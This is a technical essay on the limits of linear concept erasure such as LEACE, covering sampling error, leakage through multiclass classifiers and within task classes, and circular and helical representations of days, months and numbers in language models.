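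If we replace −9 with −M and adjust the probabilities to keep the means at 0, the threshold is right in M/(M + 1) of cases. This approaches 100% as M grows but can't reach it, because if a threshold separated the classes perfectly, their means would lie on opposite sides of it.

Ranking has the same problem. Researchers often measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen member of one class scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, where 0.5 is chance. In the example, a random member of class A has a higher value than a random member of class B with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. He, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear score can still be informative under AUROC when the class means are equal, but that a linear probe that minimises log loss on the same data gives every input the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

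At first sight the example contradicts another result in *LEACE*, which lists one more condition equivalent to linear guardedness: every linear predictor exhibits statistical parity. In fairness research, parity usually concerns decisions, for instance that a classifier accepts the same share of each group. Here the threshold accepts 90% of class A and 10% of class B. But the paper's appendix defines statistical parity as

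E[f(X) | Z = z] = E[f(X)] for every z

where f(X) is the raw score WX + b. It requires equal average scores, and in the example both averages are 0. There is no contradiction, but a company that accepts or rejects people by comparing a score with a cutoff can't rely on this kind of parity.

For decisions, the relevant guarantee is about accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that if the two groups are equally large and no linear classifier beats guessing by as much as ε, then any linear yes/no classifier gives each answer at nearly the same rate in both groups, with the differences for the two answers summing to at most 4ε. The example reaches this bound, since the threshold beats guessing by 0.4 and the differences sum to 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6.

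LEACE can produce data like the example above from ordinary correlated features. In the earlier case, where a task feature t and a concept feature c agree 80% of the time, LEACE leaves only t − 0.6c. When c is +1, this is 0.4 with probability 0.8 and −1.6 with probability 0.2, and when c is −1 the signs flip. Apart from scale, this is the example above with M = 4. Both classes have mean 0, but a threshold at 0 still recovers the concept 80% of the time.

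### Data that the eraser has not seen

Fitting LEACE on 10,000 examples makes the class means of those examples equal. The population's class means will still differ a little, because a sample mean is only an estimate.

He and colleagues work out roughly how much linear signal survives for a yes/no concept. Rescale the representation so that, within each class, every coordinate has a variance of about 1. Let δ be the true difference between the class means. A sample of n examples, of which a share p have the concept, gives the estimate δ + ξ, where each coordinate of the error ξ has a variance of about 1/(np(1 − p)). The eraser deletes the direction of δ + ξ. What survives is the part of the error at right angles to that direction, and its squared length is about

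(d − 1) / (np(1 − p))

where d is the number of dimensions. As long as the concept was strong compared with the error, its original strength drops out. In 768 dimensions with 10,000 balanced examples, a linear score aligned exactly with the remainder would have an AUROC of about 0.65 (if the classes follow bell curves). With 100,000 examples it would be about 0.55. A real adversary would do worse, because it has to estimate the direction from its own data.

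If a researcher fits the eraser and trains the linear probe on the same examples, the theorem fixes the result in advance, so the eraser cannot fail the test. A 2023 post, *evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset*, compares using the same examples with using separate ones in the language model Llama-2-7b-chat. The concept was which of two described situations is more pleasant. About 13,700 training examples were split in half, and one half was used to find the direction to remove. After LEACE or the removal of the class-mean difference, a linear classifier trained on the other half scored above 50%, while one trained on the eraser's own half scored about 50%.

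He and colleagues found the same pattern on a larger scale with CelebA, a set of 202,599 photographs of faces. They tested 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, using representations from four image models. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 every time. On photographs of other people, linear adversaries had an average AUROC between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model. The small excess over 0.5 is about what one would expect from sampling error.

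Sometimes more of the concept remains. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, used separate data for fitting the eraser, training the probe and testing it. LEACE removed gender and profession almost as well as possible from BERT's representations of biographies. In HuBERT, a speech model, LEACE left linear traces that a probe could detect in unseen data. When the test involved speakers absent from the eraser's data, all five methods they compared, including LEACE, left speaker identity readable. This is probably because an eraser equalises the means of only the speakers it was fitted to, and a new voice can differ from them in directions the eraser did not remove.

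More data shrinks sampling error, but it doesn't help if the new inputs come from a different distribution. In the four-point dataset from the previous section, LEACE turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₁, x₁), and x₁ carries no information about the label. Suppose that in a new population x₁ matches the label in 80% of cases. The eraser still outputs (x₁, x₁), so x₁ predicts the label with 80% accuracy.

### Classifiers with more than two answers

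An edited representation usually goes into another classifier, whose answers people then see. Ravfogel and colleagues show that the answers of a linear profession classifier can reveal gender even when no linear predictor can recover gender from the representation. This can happen when the classifier has more than two possible answers, while a classifier with only two can avoid it.

When the classifier has only two possible answers, its output shows which side of a flat boundary an input falls on. Someone who sees only this output can guess "woman" for one side and "man" for the other, or make the same guess for both. Either way, the classifier and the guess together amount to a single linear classifier, so they shouldn't do better than the linear classifiers that the eraser has already blocked.

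The formal theorem also requires that the predictors in V output only two probabilities, δ and 1 − δ, depending on the side of the boundary. The +1/−9 example shows why some such condition is necessary. That representation is guarded under ordinary log loss, but a classifier that reports "positive" or "negative" identifies the class correctly 90% of the time. With two-valued predictors and δ = 0.9, the threshold classifier has a much lower loss than a constant guess, so the example no longer counts as guarded.

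A classifier with more than two classes can reveal a concept that the representation linearly guards. Suppose four clusters at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) are coloured red, blue, red and blue. Both colours have their mean at the origin, so the representation linearly guards the colour. A four-way classifier can still predict the quadrant. It scores each quadrant by taking the dot product of the input with weights such as α(1, 1) or α(−1, 1), then converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by their sum. For the point (1, 1), the scores are 2α, 0, −2α and 0, so with α = 3 the correct quadrant gets a probability of 99.5%. A second linear classifier that receives only the predicted quadrant can then predict the colour every time.

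The four scores are linear in the input, so they contain no linear information about colour. The classifier then turns the scores into an answer, and that step is nonlinear. Ravfogel and colleagues prove more generally that if flat boundaries can divide the space into regions that each contain only one value of the concept, then the concept can be recovered almost completely from the answers of some multiclass linear model.

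One experiment used R-LACE to remove gender from BERT's representations of biographies, which left linear gender classifiers at most 2% above the majority baseline. When ordinary classifiers chose between two professions, their answers revealed little about gender. A softmax classifier with between 2 and 64 possible answers was then trained together with another classifier that guessed gender from the answer alone. Four to eight possible answers were enough to recover gender almost perfectly.

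This is a worst case, since the answers no longer stood for professions. The training could assign them whatever meaning revealed the most about gender, and the combined system is in effect a small neural network with four to eight hidden units. The result is weak evidence of how much a normal profession classifier leaks, but it undermines an argument from earlier work on erasure, that the last layer of a language model can't recover an erased concept because that layer is linear. But the layer's scores then go through a softmax with one answer for every token in the vocabulary.

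### Reading the concept within a task class

Suppose a hospital shares representations of chest X-rays so that other researchers can train a detector for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. It wants to hide whether each patient had a chest tube, a treatment for that condition. Because the two go together, anyone who knows the diagnosis can already make a good guess about the tube. He et al. call this guess imputation and distinguish it from conditional leakage, which is what the representation reveals about the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

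Let W be the task label (the diagnosis) and Z the concept (the tube), both coded 0 or 1. The covariance that a linear eraser sets to zero breaks down into parts:

Cov(X, Z) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here q is the share of inputs with W = 1. Within task class w, c_w is the covariance between the representation and the concept, ρ_w is the share of inputs that have the concept, and μ_w is the mean representation.

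After erasure the left side is zero. ρ₁ and ρ₀ differ if the concept is associated with the task, and μ₁ and μ₀ differ if a linear probe can still predict the task. When both conditions hold, the last term is nonzero, and c₀ and c₁ have to cancel it, so they can't both be zero. The eraser therefore leaves a linear trace of the concept inside at least one task class. This holds for LEACE, SPLINCE and any other eraser that keeps the linear task signal. In the t − 0.6c example, the value is either 0.4 or 1.6 when the task label is +1, so anyone who knows the task label can recover the concept perfectly.

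The experiments in *LEACE* on BERT representations of biographies may show this effect. One measure of bias is the gap between how often a classifier correctly identifies the profession of women and of men in that profession. The root mean square of this gap across professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after erasure. When the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the edited representations, it rose to 0.158, even though the mean representations of women and men were equal.

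He and colleagues measured conditional leakage directly on 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. Pneumothorax appears in 3,196 of them and a chest tube in 1,423, and 1,253 show both. RAD-DINO, a neural network for chest X-rays, turned each image into 768 numbers. The researchers fitted the erasers on one group of patients, trained adversaries on another and tested on a third. Each adversary was either a logistic regression or a small neural network, whichever did better on validation data. They compared LEACE with their own variant, TC-LEACE, which deletes c₀ and c₁ but leaves alone the part of the covariance that comes from the diagnosis.

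| AUROC | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, from the representation alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within diagnosis groups | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within diagnosis groups, logistic regression only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |

Within diagnosis groups, an adversary with only the LEACE version of the representation reached an AUROC of 0.771, well above the 0.578 that the researchers had set as the limit for noise. Two common checks would have passed this version. A linear probe on the fitting data had an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Across all diagnoses, the adversary reached 0.804, less than the 0.886 from knowing only the diagnosis, so the representation seemed to add nothing.

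Much of that 0.771 is nonlinear leakage, which LEACE doesn't claim to prevent. The logistic regression's 0.606 is more surprising, and some of it is sampling error. To separate out the sampling error, the researchers also fitted the erasers on the images to be shared, so that the guarantees held exactly for those images. After LEACE, logistic regression still reached 0.564 among patients without pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with it. After TC-LEACE, it reached 0.502 and 0.483. The trace that the algebra predicts is therefore real but small in this dataset. The evidence is thin for patients without pneumothorax, because only 170 of their images show a tube.

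LEACE also hurt performance on the task, lowering linear detection of pneumothorax from 0.907 to 0.731, because it removed much of the information about the diagnosis along with the information about the tube. TC-LEACE avoided most of this loss, but it did not make the tube noticeably harder to detect within diagnosis groups.

On CelebA, small neural networks given the task label had a conditional AUROC between 0.860 and 0.900 after LEACE, and they did about as well without the label. Linear recovery was again modest. For CLIP, one of the four image models, a logistic regression given the task label averaged 0.579 over all pairs and 0.619 over the third of pairs with the strongest association.

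Post-hoc orthogonalisation, a defence that other researchers proposed for medical images, makes the same kind of label-dependent shift as Oracle LEACE, so it can also add information about the label. On the X-rays, it raised the neural-network adversary's AUROC within diagnosis groups from 0.877 to 0.944.

Even when a representation is fully independent of a concept, the concept can still be recoverable by combining the representation with other information. Let W and Z be independent fair coin flips, where Z is the concept, and let the representation record only whether they match. The representation is independent of Z, so no predictor can learn anything about Z from it alone, but a predictor that also has W can always determine Z.

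## Circular and curved representations found in language models

The shape that a concept's values form in representation space affects how much of the concept a linear eraser leaves behind. Researchers have found circles, helices and other curves for several concepts in language models.

### Three different claims

When researchers call a concept circular or curved, they may be making any of three claims:

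- The concept needs more than one dimension, so no single direction captures it.
- Its values lie on a curve. For example, the average representations of Monday to Sunday follow one another around a loop.
- The points between the values mean something. The point halfway between Monday and Tuesday might represent midnight, or uncertainty about which of the two days it is.

A concept can need several dimensions without forming a curve. For example, seven dog breeds could each have their own direction, in no particular order. One can also draw a smooth loop through seven points even if the model never produces a representation between them.

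As a concept's value changes, its representations trace a curve or surface, which researchers call a representation manifold. The manifold's linear span, the smallest flat subspace that contains it, often has more dimensions than the manifold. A circle and a helix are both one-dimensional, because a single number gives the position on each, but the circle spans two dimensions and the helix spans three.

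Linear probes can often identify a concept's values even when their representations lie on a curve. If the seven days of the week are spaced evenly around a circle, a straight line can separate any one day from the other six, so a linear probe can identify each day. A straight line cannot, however, separate a cluster of points from a ring that surrounds it.

### The weekday and month circles

The claim that a concept needs several dimensions requires a careful definition, since anyone can put two unrelated one-dimensional features side by side and call the pair two-dimensional. Engels and colleagues define a feature as a function that assigns a vector to every input on which the feature is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift splits these vectors into two parts, a and b, such that either

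- a and b are statistically independent, p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), or
- the inputs fall into two groups, and b is always zero in one of them.

Latitude and longitude might be reducible in the first way, and dog breeds that each have their own direction might be reducible in the second. A feature is irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it in either way.

A circle is irreducible. A point's horizontal position on it always carries some information about its vertical position (at the far right, the height must be zero), and rotating the circle doesn't change that. No straight line contains more than two of the circle's points. Seven exact points, one for each day of the week, would fail the strict test, because a line through two of them holds two sevenths of the inputs if the days are equally common. In practice, Engels and colleagues use two scores that allow for degrees, the smallest mutual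 information between a and b over all rotations and the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow band.

They searched for irreducible features with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that learn to rebuild each representation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. A penalty discourages the autoencoder from using many directions at once. With only two directions for a circle, it would need both for almost every point, so it tends to learn many directions that fan out across the plane instead. Neighbouring directions in the fan are similar, which suggests a search method:

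1. Group the dictionary's directions by how similar they are.
2. Rebuild each representation using only the directions in one group.
3. Score the resulting cloud of points for irreducibility, or look at it.

For GPT-2, this gave 1,000 groups. The groups for days of the week, months and years of the 20th century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, and all three contained circles. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. The circles appear most clearly in the second and third principal components. Principal components are the directions in which the points vary most, in decreasing order. The first component measures how strongly the feature is active and sets the circle's radius, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

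To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar prompts about months. Guessing would get about 7 of the weekday prompts and 12 of the month prompts right.

| Model | Weekdays, correct of 49 | Months, correct of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

They then edited the representation of the word "Monday" while Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B processed the prompt. A linear map, fitted on the top five principal components, took each representation to a point on a circle,

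(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

where α is the number of the day. The researchers moved this point to the position of another day, such as Thursday, and replaced everything else in the representation with its average over all the prompts. If the model uses the circle, its answer should change from Wednesday to Saturday.

In early layers, this edit shifted the output almost as much as copying in the entire representation from a prompt about the target day. It usually worked better than copying in only the top five principal components. Tests with points at other angles and distances from the centre suggested that Mistral encodes the day in the angle.

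So a point on a circle is enough to specify the starting day for these models. The experiment doesn't show that the circle is necessary, because averaging everything else would also have removed any second copy of the day. The researchers averaged everything else deliberately, since a second copy could have interfered with the edit.

The map from the representation to the circle is linear, since the circle lies in a low-dimensional subspace, as Engels and colleagues note.

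### Whether the arcs between days mean anything

Engels and colleagues noticed that representations of days and months cluster at the corners of a heptagon and a dodecagon, respectively, with nothing in between. To test whether other times could fall between the corners, they gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The representations of early phrases moved towards the previous day and those of late phrases towards the next, which suggested that the circle might represent time continuously.

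In *Spokes, Not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue that the days of the week behave more like seven separate states than a ring. They drew a smooth loop through the average representations of the seven days in Llama-3.1-8B and looked for anything that lies on the arcs between them.

One experiment used short sentences that combined 22 clock times with the seven days of the week. Almost all the variation between hours (99.8%) lay outside the plane of the weekday circle, and the main direction for clock time was almost perpendicular to that plane, at an angle of 88°. Clock time shifted the representation within the plane by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size.

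The shift within the plane also seems to have no effect on how the model uses the time. When the researchers moved a day halfway towards its neighbour in prompts about events such as a train's departure, the predicted time changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large shift outside the ring, along the direction that separates late from early, moved the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

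Uncertainty about the day didn't fill the arcs either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the representation stayed near the line from the centre of the circle to one of the two days. As the two days became more equally likely, it moved inwards along that line. At an even split, its distance from the centre was 21–27% smaller than when the sentence committed to one day. (For neighbouring days, the two lines are too close together to separate the clusters cleanly.)

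The ring was less clear in natural text at first. In 32,799 excerpts from web pages, each ending in the name of a day, the typical scatter within one day was 0.65 times the radius of the ring, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. To find the source of the scatter, the researchers replaced the last word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, and seven distinct clusters appeared. The preceding text had mostly shifted all seven days together, without rotating the ring.

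The remaining evidence concerns sensitivity, or how much a small change at layer 2 affects layer 28. Sensitivity had seven minima around the ring, one at each day, so moving around the ring at constant speed changed the model's output in steps. Sensitivity to changes along the ring was higher between days than at them, by a factor of 3.71 in Llama, 6.68 in Mistral and 1.34 in GPT-2 XL. For changes in any direction, the factors were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. The sensitivity evidence is the weakest part of the case. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the output scores for the names of days contribute substantially to the pattern, and that it is unclear whether low sensitivity reliably marks the regions a model normally uses.

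They also point out that a concept with seven values is especially likely to look discrete, and that their results may not extend to a continuous concept such as colour. They don't dispute that the days lie in a circle. The evidence is fairly strong that the arcs between the days are empty in ordinary use, at least in Llama-3.1-8B.

The circle is only part of the shape, since the averages for the seven days span six dimensions, the most possible for seven classes. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) replotted the Mistral circles for days and months in three dimensions. They found that both loops also move up and down along the third dimension, which the earlier flat plots left out.

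### A circle that the arithmetic does not use

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B computes the month six months after August by adding 8 and 6 to get 14, which later layers turn into February. Small transformers that learn only modular addition instead do something like rotating a circle, which is the natural way to add days on one. Three days after Friday, for example, is three sevenths of a turn from Friday.

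Copying parts of a representation from one prompt to another showed where the model did the calculation. An optimisation procedure searched for small subspaces (eight-dimensional for months and weekdays) that held the starting month, the number of months to add, or the answer. Just before the MLP in layer 18, copying the starting month changed the answer as expected more than 95% of the time. Just after it, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, which suggests that the model had already combined the two inputs. But probes couldn't reliably find a circle of answers at that position until layers 22–25.

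Copying between tasks showed that the model had calculated an ordinary sum at layer 18. The researchers took the contents of the relevant subspace from "six months after August" and inserted them into an ordinary addition prompt. The model tended to answer 14 (8 + 6), or sometimes 114. Over all the months prompts, it gave the expected sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were 100 too high as correct, and it never answered with a month. Sums of 3 and 15 both mean March but produced different numbers, so the copied contents must have held more than a position on a circle of months.

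Removing just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that MLP, lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the MLP lowered it only to 86%.

This result is compatible with the experiments by Engels and colleagues, in which moving a point around the circle changed the answer, if the model stores the starting day on a circle and then converts it to a number for the sum. Engels and colleagues moved the point at the token for the starting day, where Feucht and colleagues also found a circle. The addition happens later, at the last token of the prompt. A concept can therefore have different shapes at different tokens of the same prompt.

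Feucht and colleagues studied one model, three cyclic concepts (months, weekdays and hours) and questions that count forwards. They did not work out how the later layers turn 14 into February.

### Numbers on a helix

The numbers in this calculation have circles of their own. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the representation of a whole number a from 0 to 99 as

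h_a ≈ C · B(a)

where C is a fitted matrix and B(a) is a list of functions of a. The list contains a itself, along with cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line plus one circle makes an ordinary helix, so they call this shape a generalised helix.

The number 37 shares a position with 7, 17 and 27 on the circle with period 10, so this circle gives its last digit. The circle with period 2 shows that 37 is odd. The line and the circle with period 100 give its rough size.

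The list has nine functions, so the helix spans at most nine dimensions. For whole numbers a, the limit is eight, because the sine with period 2, sin(πa), is always zero. The period-2 "circle" is therefore two points, one for even numbers and one for odd.

To check that models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, a prompt with the wrong first number. They then replaced that number's representation with different versions of the right number's representation and measured how much each raised the model's score for the correct answer. At the best layer, the complete original representation raised the score by 8.34, the helix fit by 7.21, a version built from principal components by 6.13, and a polynomial fit by 3.09. Fitting a helix to the numbers in random order produced nothing the model could use, so the formula isn't flexible enough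 to fit arbitrary data. Deleting the helix dimensions from the representation hurt addition about as much as deleting the entire representation.

The helix did worse than principal components on three other tasks: integer division by 5 (4.55 against 5.24), multiplication by 1.5 (5.16 against 6.65) and solving x − a = 0 (4.56 against 4.77). Kantamneni and Tegmark infer that number representations may contain structure that the helix misses. An eraser that removed only the fitted helix might therefore leave some information about the number.

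### Character counts and beliefs

Some concepts with curved representations never appear as words in the text. To break lines at a fixed width, for example, a language model must track how many characters are in the current line, although its input is tokens rather than characters. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents this count on low-dimensional curved manifolds. Each sparse feature covers part of a curve, much as each place cell in an animal's brain responds to a particular location.

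Attention heads then twist the curves to estimate the distance to the end of the line. Next, the model arranges its estimates at right angles to each other, so that a linear classifier could separate the cases where the model should break the line from those where it shouldn't.

A neat curve does not guarantee good performance. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), a model fine-tuned with an idealised helix as the target for its character counts had an average line-breaking error of 7.3 characters. Fine-tuning on line breaking itself reduced the error to 4.6.

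*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) studies a concept that is continuous by construction. The researchers gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the true distribution, so the model had in effect inferred the distribution's mean and standard deviation. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700, the representations traced a smooth curve, and varying the standard deviation produced another curve.

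Linear methods could read these curves easily. A linear classifier could tell nine means apart with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. But a probe trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from one of 350 worked only on nearby values, because the direction that separates nearby means turns as the mean changes. So a concept can be linearly decodable even if no single direction works over its whole range.

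Sarfati and colleagues also moved a representation for a mean of 300 along the curve towards 700. When the predicted mean reached 500, the predicted spread was still close to 100, as expected. Moving the representation in a straight line also brought the mean to 500, but made the spread much too large. Their experiments cover only numerical data, and they note that continuous quantities are harder to identify in ordinary language.

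### Steering along a curve

A similar comparison with days, months, letters and ages seems at first to contradict the finding that the arcs between days are empty. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They reduced the representations at layer 28 to 64 principal components and drew a smooth curve through the average for each answer. They chose 64 dimensions for the fit, and the curve may span fewer. They also drew a curve through the model's output probabilities.

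Distances along the representation curve correlated strongly with distances along the output curve, at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. Straight-line distances between the representations correlated less strongly with distances along the output curve, at 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages.

The researchers then moved representations from one answer to another. Moving along the curve from Monday to Thursday shifted probability through Tuesday and Wednesday. Moving in a straight line tended to make probability jump between days that weren't neighbours, and sometimes made a word unrelated to the task more likely than any day. The paths along the curve stayed closer to the model's normal outputs than the straight paths did, by a factor of 2.8 on average.

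Gupta and colleagues argue that the output changes smoothly because the intervention is so close to it. At layer 28, a representation halfway between two answers splits the probability between them almost directly. When they used the same prompts but moved the representation of the starting day's word at layer 2, the output changed in steps, because 26 more layers processed the result. The experiment by Wurgaft and colleagues is therefore good evidence that the order of values around the curve affects the output, but much weaker evidence that the model normally represents anything between Monday and Tuesday.

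### Why such shapes arise

One explanation is that curves make more information available to linear operations. Suppose a model represents years along a straight line. A weighted sum can increase or decrease from 1900 to 1999, but it can't be highest in 1950. If the line bends, so that one coordinate holds z and another z² (with z running from 0 to 1 over the century), the weighted sum z − z² peaks in the middle. The next layer applies a linear map to its input, so it can then detect the middle of the century directly.

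Modell and colleagues generalize the argument. If a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates must be able to produce any polynomial in z up to degree p, the representation needs p + 1 coordinates, for 1, z, z², and so on up to zᵖ. If all representations must also have the same length, it needs one more. The curve therefore occupies a subspace of p + 2 dimensions, although z is a single number. In GPT-2, the years of the 20th century form a bending curve of this sort, and their order along it is almost exactly chronological (rank correlation above 0.99).

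Another explanation starts from the training text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) observe that how often two months appear together depends only on the time between them, so March and April appear together about as often as June and July. They prove that this symmetry determines the shape of the representations in word embedding models, and their predictions also match the representations in large language models.

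The reason it produces a circle is a standard fact about matrices. Put the co-occurrence rates in a 12 × 12 table, with one row and one column for each month. Because of the symmetry, every row is the previous row shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of any such table are waves, with values

cos(2πkm/12) and sin(2πkm/12)

for month m, where k is the number of cycles per year. A model that compresses the table keeps the strongest waves. If neighbouring months co-occur most, these tend to be the slow ones. The cosine and sine for k = 1 are the coordinates of twelve points around a circle.

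For the seven days of the week, the frequency k can be 1, 2 or 3, and each frequency contributes two dimensions. The total is six dimensions, the same number that the weekday averages span in Llama. The wave with k = 1 traces the familiar circle, and the waves with k = 2 and k = 3 bend the curve out of the circle's plane.

The shape also survived when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence in which two months appear together. They show that this is expected if a hidden variable, such as the time of year, governs which words the months appear with. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the proof to other symmetries, including those of major and minor chords, for which it predicts the circle of fifths from music theory.

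These explanations are compatible, but the statistical one better explains GPT-2, which has circles for days and months yet does hardly better than guessing on arithmetic with them. Finding a circle is therefore poor evidence that a model uses it to calculate.

### How common they are

Engels and colleagues automatically searched 1,000 groups in GPT-2 and highlighted only three as interpretable circles. They don't know whether such features are rare, whether most have more than two dimensions, or whether their method missed some. The method scores two-dimensional slices, so it would probably miss a shape that needs six or eight dimensions.

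*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests that curvature is widespread. For four behavioural concepts, including power-seeking and wealth-seeking, it measured the ratio of the shortest path through the data to the straight-line distance between the same two points. This ratio should be close to 1 in a flat space, but it was often much higher and varied by concept.

This is weaker evidence than a fitted circle or helix. The researchers estimated the paths with an ensemble of neural networks, using a measure that lengthens any path through regions where the networks disagree. A flat space with gaps in the data could therefore also give a high ratio. The ratio may also depend on how the networks scale their compressed codes, because the straight-line distance is measured between those codes.

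Researchers who looked for curves in concepts with ordered values have usually found them. Besides days, months, years and numbers, Wurgaft and colleagues found curves for letters and ages, and Modell and colleagues found loops for colours and calendar dates in one of OpenAI's text embedding models. Curves are less common among concepts in general than these results suggest, because researchers chose concepts likely to have them. Gender and profession, two of the most common targets in erasure research, have no natural order, and none of these studies tested them.

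## What linear erasure does to a concept on a circle

Whether LEACE removes a concept from a circle depends mostly on how the researcher codes the concept label. On a circle of seven days, LEACE erases the concept completely with one coding but leaves every day identifiable with another. On some other circles, LEACE removes nothing with certain codings. These results come from applying the LEACE formula to idealised points, not from measurements on a model.

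### Seven days, seven categories

Place the seven days at equal distances around a circle of radius 1. Day k has the representation

x = (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7)

with Monday as k = 0 and Sunday as k = 6. If all days are equally common, the mean is the centre of the circle. Each coordinate has variance 1/2 and the two have zero covariance, so Σ_XX is half the identity matrix. Whitening therefore just multiplies everything by √2, and unwhitening undoes it. The LEACE projection is orthogonal here, and it deletes exactly the directions in which the class means differ.

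With seven categories, one per day, each class mean is that day's point. Column k of the cross-covariance matrix Σ_XZ is day k's point divided by 7. The seven columns span a plane, so the matrix has rank 2, and LEACE deletes both dimensions, mapping every day to (0, 0).

After linear erasure, nothing in the plane distinguishes one day from another, so no predictor, linear or nonlinear, can recover the day from it. Linear erasure can therefore succeed even when a concept is represented on a circle.

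### Erasing the weekend

Suppose the researcher wants to hide only whether a day falls on the weekend. Saturday and Sunday average to (0.20, −0.88), and the five working days average to (−0.08, 0.35). Both means lie on one line through the centre, so the rank is 1 and LEACE deletes the direction of that line. Each day keeps its position along the perpendicular direction. The table shows these positions and the result of erasing a second label, the day's number from 0 to 6.

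| Day | Original point | After erasing "weekend" | After erasing the day number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | 0 | −0.62 |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | −0.78 | −1.00 |
| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | −0.97 | −0.62 |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | −0.43 | 0.22 |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | 0.43 | 0.90 |

After the weekend erasure, the weekend days and the working days both average 0, so the equal-means theorem applies and no linear predictor of the weekend beats a constant guess. The theorem doesn't cover threshold rules, but they get at most five of the seven days right, the same as always answering "working day". A band rule that answers "weekend" when the coordinate's absolute value is between 0.2 and 0.6 gets all seven right.

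All seven days still have different positions after the erasure, so it has removed none of the log₂ 7 ≈ 2.81 bits needed to identify a day.

A linear classifier can even name the day. Let v be the remaining coordinate and v_k its value for day k. Give each day the score

v_k·v − v_k²/2

and pick the highest. Every score is linear in v, and the winner is always the day whose value is closest to v. Anyone who builds an ordinary day-of-the-week classifier on the edited representation therefore learns which inputs concern the weekend. In the experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues on BERT, the researchers had to train a classifier to leak gender through its answers. Here a classifier built for an innocent purpose leaks the erased concept.

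Training a second linear classifier after erasure is a common check, but it would miss the remnant. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) uses this check to test whether a single direction in a model's token embeddings records whether a word takes "a" or "an". It deletes the direction found by one linear classifier, trains a second on what remains, and concludes that the feature is one-dimensional. The weekend would also appear one-dimensional under this test, because the second classifier would fail despite the remnant. The paper's conclusion may well be right, but ruling out a remnant of this kind would take a nonlinear probe.

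### Erasing the day as a number

A researcher might instead label the days 0 to 6. The covariance of the representation with this label is the vector (−0.50, −1.04). A linear regression on the representation explains 66% of the variance in the day number before erasure and none afterwards.

LEACE again deletes one direction, but a different one. It flattens the circle onto the diameter that passes through Thursday, so days equally far from Thursday land on the same spot. Monday merges with Sunday, Tuesday with Saturday, and Wednesday with Friday, while Thursday stays alone. The remaining information is

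3 × (2/7) log₂(7/2) + (1/7) log₂ 7 = 1.95 bits

out of 2.81. A classifier can now name the right day 4 times in 7, compared with 1 in 7 for guessing.

Strangely, no predictor can use this information to lower its squared error on the day number. Monday and Sunday have the numbers 0 and 6, which average 3. Tuesday and Saturday average 3 as well, and so do Wednesday and Friday, and Thursday is 3. The best guess is 3 whatever the representation, even for a neural network of unlimited size. A researcher who tested the erasure with nonlinear regression would find that it explained nothing and might wrongly conclude that the day had gone. (The theorem makes no promise about classifiers when the label is a number.)

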